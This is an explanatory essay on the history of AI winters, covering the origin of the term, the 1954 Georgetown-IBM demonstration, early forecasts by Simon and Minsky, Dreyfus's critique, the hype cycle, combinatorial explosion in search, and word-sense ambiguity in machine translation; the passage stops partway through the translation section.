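# AI winters: why they followed periods of hype, and whether 2018 was the start of another

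## What an AI winter is

An AI winter is a sustained fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and in interest in it, which happens when funders and customers withdraw because AI systems delivered less than they or the public expected. One bad year is too short to count. A general cut to science budgets doesn't count either, even if AI laboratories lose funding, because disappointment with AI didn't cause it.

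Histories of AI usually describe two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in 1987. In 2018 critics argued that deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent successes, had stopped making progress on hard tasks, and some expected a third winter.

That argument joins two claims that need separate evidence. A stall, or plateau, is a period in which AI systems stop improving much. A stall can bring on a winter, since customers who see no improvement will eventually stop paying. But laboratories can lose their grants while programs keep getting better, and investors can keep investing for years after a method has stopped improving. Evidence that a winter has begun comes from budgets, hiring or press coverage, while evidence of a stall comes from what the programs do, such as their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks researchers use to compare systems over time.

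The phrase "AI winter" dates from a boom in AI. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, opened with a worst case for five years ahead, in which the big government programmes collapse, every startup fails and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". The phrase was modelled on "nuclear winter", the hypothesis that soot from a nuclear war would chill the whole planet. *AI winter and AI bubble* (2025), a post on the blog Making Science Public, credits the phrase to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two leading AI researchers. The transcript does not support this, since Schank was on the panel but Minsky was not, and McDermott spoke of the phrase as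 already in use.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and deep learning

The history of the winters is partly a history of two rival ways of getting a computer to do something intelligent.

Symbolic AI dominated the field until the 1980s. The programmer represents a problem in symbols (words, logical formulas, a description of a chess position) and writes rules for manipulating them. The program then searches from the present state, working out every state it can reach in one permitted step, then every state it can reach from those, until it finds the goal or runs out of time. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had running by 1956, proved theorems in formal logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

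An expert system is a later kind of symbolic program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that engineers built these systems by interviewing the specialists, writing candidate rules, running the program on test cases, and tracing each mistake back through the chain of rules that produced it. XCON, which worked out how to configure orders for the computer maker DEC, started with 480 rules. The approach is attractive because a person can read the rules and see why the program reached its answer, but people also have to write the rules and keep correcting them.

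A neural network contains no such rules. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network's behavior therefore depends on its weights, which change during training. The network receives an example, and a procedure compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The best-known early machine of this kind was Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, a crude camera of 400 pixels fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs.

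Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise only a very limited range of patterns. Extra layers between input and output remove this limit but make training harder, because a signal then reaches the output along many paths and it is not obvious which weights caused a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a solution called backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

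Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers (hence "deep") on large amounts of data. It also needs a great deal of compute, the total calculation used to train or run a model. These requirements help explain why a technique published in 1986 took until the 2010s to become widely accepted in the field. The trained networks lack the readability of symbolic programs, because no single weight corresponds to a piece of knowledge that someone wrote down.

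### A short chronology

- 1956: A summer workshop at Dartmouth launched the field under the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester had proposed it the year before, on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500.
- 1962: ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (later DARPA), opened an office for information processing and soon became the main funder of American AI.
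- 1966: A scientific panel known as ALPAC reported unfavourably on machine translation, and American funding for it dried up.
- Early 1970s: In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile review of AI research. In the United States, Congress confined ARPA to work with a direct military purpose, and the leading AI laboratories lost money.
- Early to mid-1980s: Expert systems drew in startups, large companies and governments. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of $1 billion.
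- From 1987: The market for computers specialised for AI programming collapsed, and DARPA gave up its flagship project for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of the year. Most of the expert-systems industry followed.
- 2012: AlexNet, a deep network that Hinton built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, beat all its competitors by a wide margin in the ImageNet image recognition contest. Investors and companies rushed back.
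- 2018: Critics argued that deep learning had stalled. The Turing Award for the same year, the highest honour in computer science, went to Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for developing it.

### What can be counted

Researchers cannot measure an AI winter directly, but they can track research grants, company investment, the number of people in the field, and how often people write about it. Each of these measures has weaknesses.

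Grants are the natural measure for the early decades, when the field depended on very few sponsors. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford, so a change of mind in one office could look like the collapse of the whole field. The totals are hard to establish, however. The National Research Council notes that Project MAC, a large ARPA-funded computing project at MIT, passed about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget to AI with few specific objectives, and a historian adding up AI funding has to decide how to count such money.

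The standard series on company investment in AI is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics from Stanford HAI, a university institute. It adds together mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment such as venture capital, and public offerings of shares. An acquisition mostly moves a company from one owner to another, yet a handful of very large ones can swing the total for a year. The series begins in 2013, so it can't be used to compare a modern dip with 1987.

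Head counts come from professional societies and conferences. According to Haigh's figures in Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) tracks public interest in AI through more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016. Paid crowd workers rated each paragraph that mentioned AI or robots for relevance and optimism. AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell from the start of the 1987 winter, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole thirty years, so the winter, at least in this newspaper, looks more like a drop in coverage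 than hostile coverage.

These measures disagree about when the second winter ended. The low point is 1995 in the newspaper and about 1999 at the conferences, while in Google's large collection of English-language books, mentions of AI had dropped below a third of their peak by 2010 and were still falling. Published dates vary too, most commonly 1974 to 1980 for the first winter and 1987 to either 1993 or 2000 for the second. Haigh calls the second "a two-decade slump" in one column and places it in the 1990s and early 2000s in another, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM. All of these dates are conventions, and the later end dates fit some measures better than others. The dates also depend on the country, since funding for AI and publications about it rose steadily in South Korea through the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the American field was shrinking.

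The first AI winter, in the 1970s, may not have happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered, but notes that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Whether the 1970s count as a winter depends on how much weight one gives to the budgets of a few famous laboratories.

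The 1990s are the best evidence that an AI winter can happen while the technology is still improving. In the 1970s a group at IBM began working on speech recognition without hand-written grammar rules. Its program used a very large body of text to estimate how likely each English word was to follow another, then used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary home computer could take continuous dictation with software based on the same approach. Neural networks also improved, and in 1996 NCR put one from Bell Labs that read digits into its commercial cheque-processing machines. Both technologies reached the market while attendance at AI conferences was falling towards its low point.

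By 1995, the market for symbolic AI had collapsed, and its methods had not spread far beyond the problems researchers chose for demonstrations. So someone who took "AI" to mean symbolic AI could fairly have reported both a winter and a stall. IBM did not call its speech research AI, and neural network researchers mostly preferred the label "machine learning".

This habit of renaming distorts any measure that relies on the words "artificial intelligence". McDermott foresaw it in 1984, when the worst case he described included everyone hurriedly changing the names of their projects. DARPA's 1989 plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing similarly replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" among the programme's goals. Galanos (2023) argues in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* that such cases are a reason to drop the seasonal language, because "winter" falsely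 suggests a dormant technology. The point about dormancy seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the metaphor than to the definition, since funding and interest did fall, whatever engineers were achieving under other names.

Investment in AI can also fall without a winter. By Stanford HAI's count, worldwide corporate investment in AI dropped 44 percent in two years, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $253.3 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. During this decline, near the end of 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI went from a specialist subject to a widely discussed one. Someone looking only at the investment figures might well have mistaken the decline for a third winter. Investment recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and reached $581.7 billion in 2025.

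## How small successes became large promises

### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at its New York headquarters, IBM showed reporters and government officials a computer translating Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine, an IBM 701, produced an English sentence every six or seven seconds. Linguists at Georgetown University had supplied the sentences and the rules. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success". The next day, in a front-page *New York Times* story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the device could store or languages it could translate. Other newspapers wrote of an "electronic brain" and a "robot brain".

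The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and a few code numbers. The rules compared the codes of neighbouring entries to decide which equivalent to print and whether to swap the order of two words. For instance, the stem *ugl-* can belong to the Russian word for "angle" or the word for "coal". A code on the stem made the program check the ending that followed, and the code on that ending selected "angle" for *-a* or "coal" for *-ya*.

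The linguists had chosen their material to suit these rules. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, examined the sentences and codes and found that most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry built on a few patterns (alcohol out of potatoes, starch out of potatoes, iron out of ore). Paul Garvin, the linguist who wrote the rules, stored each main verb whole, in a single form, so the program never had to conjugate. The sample had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Reporters preferred the handful of general sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", but Garvin had written dictionary entries and codes especially for those. A bigger dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns, but it would not have helped with general prose.

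The program really did produce the translations by its rules, and IBM was open about how small the demonstration was, giving the number of rules and words in its press release. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, called the trial a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also forecast that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages, and he told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

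Accounts of the demonstration often put the number of sentences at 49, as Hutchins (2001) did, which matches the list Garvin printed in 1967. IBM counted more than sixty. *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, a longer study by Hutchins, added examples from newspapers and the 1966 ALPAC report for a total of 65, some of them variants of one another.

Other translation researchers were dismissive. They disliked research conducted through newspapers and suspected that the computer had stored some of the sentences whole. The demonstration still attracted funding, though slowly. Soviet researchers read about it and had a similar prototype by early 1956. That June the Georgetown group won a National Science Foundation grant, with funds that came from the CIA, and grew to more than twenty researchers. The group spent a few months examining the 1954 codes, then abandoned that approach.

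Hutchins argues that over the following decade, the 1954 demonstration made sponsors more generous to machine translation and less inquisitive than they should have been. It also harmed the field later, when the ALPAC panel pointed out that its translations had needed no editing while those of later Georgetown systems did. The panel was judging full-scale systems against a few dozen hand-picked sentences.

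### Chess and the forecasts of Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the builders of the Logic Theorist, made the most famous set of forecasts in November 1957. Machines already existed, he told his audience, that could think, learn and create, and within a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Within ten years, he predicted:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
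- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain outside the machine's reach. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design better machines would arrive by 1978, and in 1970 he moved a similar forecast to about 1994, give or take ten years. After a 1958 Navy demonstration of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its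 existence.

Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources. Much of his explanation for why able scientists believed them concerns chess. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the historian Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the first AI researchers thought a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior. If so, a researcher could isolate those principles in any task that required intelligence and then apply them to the rest. Chess was a convenient place to look because it has exact rules and a clear winner.

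The weak premise is that whatever makes a player good at chess also makes that player good at other things. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves mention the obvious counterexamples, brilliant chess players with no other remarkable gift and brilliant people who play chess badly. A program might also win by some means that is of no use outside the game. (IBM's Deep Blue did beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.)

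By one account, the early researchers also regarded their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that a few years would solve. Progress was fast at the time. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky pointed out that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two years before. He doubted that the same machine with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible.

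Forecasts also grew as people repeated them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected examples for the RAND Corporation, which worked largely for the US Air Force. The best of them is his account of computer chess in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). It begins with a sober survey in 1955 by Allen Newell, who thought the methods he was suggesting for chess were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a reduced board and beat a beginner. In 1958 Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw described a more elaborate program, which they admitted was not fully debugged but called good in the opening. By 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was telling philosophers in New York that chess machines could answer the moves of a master game with textbook replies into the middle game, and another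 speaker at the same meeting said that machines already played well. In October 1960 the Newell, Shaw and Simon program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

Dreyfus meant his writing to hurt, and he picked the cases that suited him, but the sequence of events he describes is specific enough to check. As with the press coverage in 1954, the people closest to the program stated its limits, and others left them out when they repeated the claim.

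### The first-step fallacy

All of these forecasts depend on what is now called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the hard case. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who in 1951 became the first person hired to work on machine translation, and its wider use to Dreyfus. Bar-Hillel wrote that translation researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems and felt that a working system was just around the corner. They had not noticed that these were the easy problems, and that the "few" left over were very hard.

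In 1965 Dreyfus found the same reasoning in *Computers and Thought*, an anthology edited by Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. The editors defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Mitchell quotes a later version, credited to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, in which the climber is a monkey.

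The man in the tree is a few metres closer to the moon, but he is wrong to extrapolate, because the rest of the journey needs a rocket. An early success is evidence about the final goal only if the remaining problems resemble the ones already solved, and early on nobody may know whether they do. For the same reason, recognising this fallacy does not prove that a first step leads nowhere. Dostert's comparison with Kitty Hawk was accurate about the Wright brothers, whose short flights did lead to airliners. But he lacked a reason to think that translation was a similar case, and the sample he had chosen could not provide one.

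### Dreyfus's critique and its reception

Besides criticizing forecasts, Dreyfus argued that AI had a recurrent pattern of early dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. He thought the difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition all arose because programs lacked three ways of handling information that people rely on.

Dreyfus argued that chess players rely on what he called fringe consciousness. A player who remarks that an opposing rook is undefended has not examined every piece in turn. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus held that the player is vaguely aware of the whole board, and that this awareness draws attention to a promising area. The player only then starts "counting out", or going through moves one by one, which is the part that programs imitate.

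The second is the ability to tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon had improved one of their logic programs by letting it plan with only the eight essential operations. But they had chosen those eight from the full twelve themselves, so Dreyfus credited the insight to them rather than to the program.

The third, tolerance of ambiguity, matters most for language. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled. People leave meanings as vague as the situation allows. A program that has to settle every meaning before it can settle any will get stuck in a loop.

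Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas, according to how much each one depends on these abilities.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Prospects for digital computers, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Word-by-word dictionary, mazes solved by trial and error | Good |
| Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Translating natural language, riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None |
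| Simple formal | Explicit rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses, checkers, simple logic | Good |
| Complex formal | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to run through | Chess, Go | Slight |

Under this scheme, the early successes all came from the first and third areas, and researchers had wrongly taken them as evidence about the other two. This objection is more useful than the joke about the moon because it identifies in advance where easy progress should stop.

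Dreyfus's paper criticized people who had long worked with RAND, and RAND released it over the objections of Newell and Simon, according to Brey (2001), *Hubert Dreyfus*. The longest reply was a memo of several chapters by Seymour Papert at MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Muehlhauser found that few others in the field responded, and that those who did often misstated what Dreyfus had argued. McCorduck's history left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus was a badly informed critic whom researchers were right to ignore, while other historians say he was right on many counts and blame his tone. Muehlhauser expected to side with McCorduck, but after reading the 1965 paper he concluded that its criticisms of the AI of its day were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

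That verdict covers the methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus also made the broader claim, wrongly, that significant progress in the non-formal and complex formal areas would have to wait for a different sort of computer. Deep networks run on ordinary digital computers, and they are behind the advances in machine translation, image recognition and game playing that Mitchell lists. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that "digital computer" usually meant one programmed in the symbolic style. This is generous, since Dreyfus also wrote that a digital computer, by its nature as a discrete machine, cannot cope with intrinsic ambiguity. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not work for everyday language, but he mistook this for a limit on the hardware.

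### Why promises kept growing

Forecasts stayed ambitious despite disappointing results, partly because of how the field was funded. Thomas Haigh, in the Communications of the ACM column that questions the first winter, points out that early AI needed large, expensive computers and produced almost nothing that a company would buy. A few laboratories therefore had to persuade a few wealthy sponsors that spectacular success was near.

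Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a student at Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, said that researchers who depended on DARPA money had promised too much in their first proposals. When the results fell short, they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. A researcher who gave an honest estimate would have seemed to offer the sponsor less than before, and less than rivals did.

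Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, gave a similar account to *Fortune* magazine in 1982. He said AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was hard to get. He worried that the new fashion for AI would raise romantic expectations and end in disappointment, as had happened before.

Both are insiders' recollections, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of the proposals. They also fit some years better than others. In the 1960s ARPA supported its favoured groups without formal competitive review and without asking for specific results, so an inflated proposal would have gained them little. Winston placed the exaggeration in the lean years, which makes sense because a laboratory short of money has the strongest reason to oversell. If he was right, the expectation gap (the difference between what sponsors were led to expect and what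 they got) widened partly because money was already scarce, and exaggeration was a result of the cuts as well as one of their causes.

### How strong was the hype?

Popular histories tend to string together the boldest quotations, which makes the whole field look foolish. In his review, Muehlhauser accepts that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the founders expected machines of roughly human ability within a couple of decades. But he thinks people often exaggerate how much hype the best-known quotations contain.

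Simon said in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon was discussing how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon had human-level machines in mind.

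The context softens Simon's forecast less than that. He was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which each party does the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. People can have a comparative advantage at driving a digger even if machines are better at everything, including driving diggers. The passage therefore combines a moderate forecast about jobs with an extreme one about technology. Haigh also quotes Simon predicting, in the same year, that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

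Muehlhauser's case is stronger for the quotation that historians most often attribute to Minsky. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach on Shakey, a mobile robot built in California. It quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes, and would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the team never gave him a demonstration because they were changing computers throughout his visit, and that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months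 without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky expressing this view before 1981, so it may be hindsight. The *Life* quotation is best left out of the evidence. The case against Minsky is only slightly weaker without it, because he published the 1967 forecast himself.

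Published forecasts are a poor guide to what the whole field believed, because most early papers contain no forecast and people who expect slow progress have little reason to announce it. A survey avoids this problem. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence on when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years (the figures are rounded). So roughly a quarter of those who answered were about as optimistic as Minsky. The survey did not ask how confident people were, and it came near the end of the optimistic period, when some of them had probably already become less optimistic. Muehlhauser knows of no comparable poll until 2005.

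Individual scientists were also harder to classify than the famous quotations suggest. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, seems to have made both optimistic and cautious predictions. Mitchell counts him among the optimists because in 1961 he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts him among the cautious, based on a panel talk from the same year and a 1963 article in which Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

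At that 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, described the limitations of existing AI programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false, and Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read print faster than a person. Pierce, who chaired the ALPAC panel five years later, asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

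Expectations were different in the boom of the 1980s. Muehlhauser finds that they mostly concerned the commercial promise of expert systems and hardly touched on machines with human abilities. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolate from trends in computing power. Even in the popular press, the optimism was qualified. *Fortune* opened its 1982 article by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but then explained the first-step fallacy. Two years later, Minsky and Roger Schank told the magazine that the new systems relied on 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

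The second AI winter followed expectations much more modest than Simon's. Promising a human mind in a machine can create a gap between expectations and results, but so can a company that promises a profitable product and fails to deliver it, and its customers will find out sooner.

### The hype cycle

In 1995 the consulting firm Gartner turned this kind of story into a general model, the hype cycle, which plots expectations about a new technology over time. Its five stages are an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. Following Steinert and Leifer, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain in *Semantic Web And Software Agents* that the curve combines two simpler ones. One is a bell-shaped curve of enthusiasm, which rises as excitement spreads from person to person and falls as people discover the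 technology's limits. The other is an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which climbs slowly while engineers are learning, then quickly, and then levels off.

If *h*(*t*) is enthusiasm at time *t* and *m*(*t*) is maturity, the hype cycle is their sum:

*E*(*t*) = *h*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)

At first, maturity is close to zero, so expectations follow enthusiasm. Much later, enthusiasm has faded and only maturity remains, which produces the plateau. A trough forms in between only if, for a while, enthusiasm falls faster than maturity rises, so a technology that matures quickly enough can avoid it. Under this formula, expectations can collapse even while the technology steadily improves, as speech recognition did in the 1990s.

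The model is a helpful picture of disappointment but has problems as a theory. Enthusiasm and maturity have no common unit, so their sum depends on how much weight the person drawing the curve gives each. The model also doesn't specify how long any stage lasts. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, who use the model themselves, concede that the literature offers firms and investors little guidance on when to get in or out.

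The history of AI does not fit a single curve either. Neural networks went through several rounds of excitement and disappointment before the 2010s. So did software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In 1996 one researcher warned that an information-based company that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but within a few years wrote that expectations had been too high. Agents came back with web services, and again with the AI assistants of the 2020s. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen respond by treating AI as many technologies, each with its own hype cycle, and these cycles overlap. That description is reasonable, but it removes most of the model's content, because enough overlapping curves can reproduce any history.

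They also gathered 16 published drawings of AI's summers and winters and rescaled each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest −10. The drawings typically show the years from 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None of them marks a boom in software agents or the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by programs, although research on the Semantic Web surged between 2000 and 2010. The exercise measures how people remember the field, and they seem to remember its history as smoother than it was.

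Cases picked because they rose, fell and recovered cannot show how often technologies follow the hype curve. A proper test would start with every technology at its trigger and count how many reached each later stage, including those that vanished. Studying only the survivors makes the curve look like a law, and its shape encourages investors to assume that a trough leads to a plateau. Machine translation did eventually reach a plateau, but with methods that owed nothing to Garvin's codes, which his colleagues had given up by 1957.

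## Why the early methods failed on larger problems

When researchers moved from demonstrations to larger tasks, each method failed for a different reason. Search programs ran out of time, and translation programs lacked the everyday knowledge people use to work out what a word means. Nobody knew a reliable way to train a neural network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

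A symbolic chess program picks its move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth, where it scores every position by a crude rule such as counting the pieces. Then it works backwards, assuming each side makes the move that is best for it. If there are *b* choices at each turn and the program looks *d* half-moves (single turns by one player) ahead, it has to score *b*ᵈ positions.

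A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking ahead ten half-moves, or five turns for each side, gives 35¹⁰, about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions. A computer that scored a million positions a second, far more than any machine of the 1960s could manage, would need 87 years to choose one move. Faster hardware helps little because two more half-moves multiply the work by 35 × 35 = 1,225, so even a machine a thousand times faster couldn't look two half-moves further in the same time.

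The combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. It makes small demonstrations misleading. A computer that could search four half-moves ahead in chess in a second and a half would need most of a century to search ten.

Pruning is the standard remedy. Suppose the program has fully examined move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the game level. It turns to move B and finds that the first reply it considers wins the program's queen for nothing. The opponent could always choose that reply, so B is worse than A whatever the other 34 replies lead to, and the program can skip them and everything that follows. Its final choice is as good as a full search would have made. In the best case, for an even depth *d*, the number of positions falls from *b*^*d* to 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1.

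| Half-moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 105 million |
| 20 | 7.6 × 10³⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ |

At ten half-moves, the search time falls from 87 years to under two minutes. But it still grows exponentially, multiplying by 35 with every two further half-moves. At twenty half-moves the computer needs about 175 years, and a machine a thousand times faster can search fewer than four half-moves deeper in the same time. The best case requires the program to examine the strongest move first every time, and a program that could do that would hardly need to search. Real programs order the moves by a quick guess, so they save less.

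A program can also discard moves that merely look bad. If it keeps only seven at each turn, looking ten half-moves ahead produces 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, positions, without relying on a lucky move order. But it will sometimes discard the winning move, because good chess moves often look bad at first.

This arithmetic does not rule out a cleverer method that avoids working through all the possibilities, but in the early 1970s theorists gave researchers reason to doubt that they would find one. One problem they studied was deciding whether a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed trip by following it on the map. Finding one can be much harder, because 20 towns can be visited in about 6 × 10¹⁶ different orders, and adding a twenty-first town multiplies that number by 20.

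Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast method for a certain puzzle in logic would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 other problems, including the round trip, have the same property, which theorists call NP-completeness. A fast method for any one of them would therefore yield a fast method for them all. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

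When AI researchers applied complexity theory to their own work, the key problems in planning, game playing, learning and reasoning all seemed to be NP-complete or worse, according to the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Thomas Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. Chess is among the worse ones, since theorists later proved that perfect play on boards of unlimited size takes exponential time. These results concern the hardest cases of a problem, so a program could still do well on easier ones. But they undermined the founders' hope that a few great principles would make search work everywhere. By then, researchers had already been running into combinatorial explosion for more than a decade.

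### The box and the pen

Early translation programs looked up each word in a dictionary and then rearranged the results to suit the grammar of the other language. Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) uses two sentences to show what goes wrong: "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river". Their surface grammar is the same, but the cook did the buying and the river is only where it happened, and Japanese expresses the two quite differently. People can tell them apart because they know that rivers don't buy things.

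Bar-Hillel, the logician behind the first-step fallacy, had already made this point about single words, using word-sense ambiguity, where a word has several meanings and only one fits. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives a short story as an example. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," and John is very happy.

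The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. In "The box was in the pen," where the box is a toy box, every competent reader chooses the playpen at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. The reader relies on knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and bilingual dictionaries and grammars don't contain that information.

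The usual answer at the time was to look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that enough words on either side would make the meaning of the middle one clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to those words, and that Weaver had assumed without saying so that it was also true of a machine. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The neighbouring words are the same in both, so a program that relies on them will translate "pen" into French as *plume* (a writing pen) both times, which is wrong in the second sentence.

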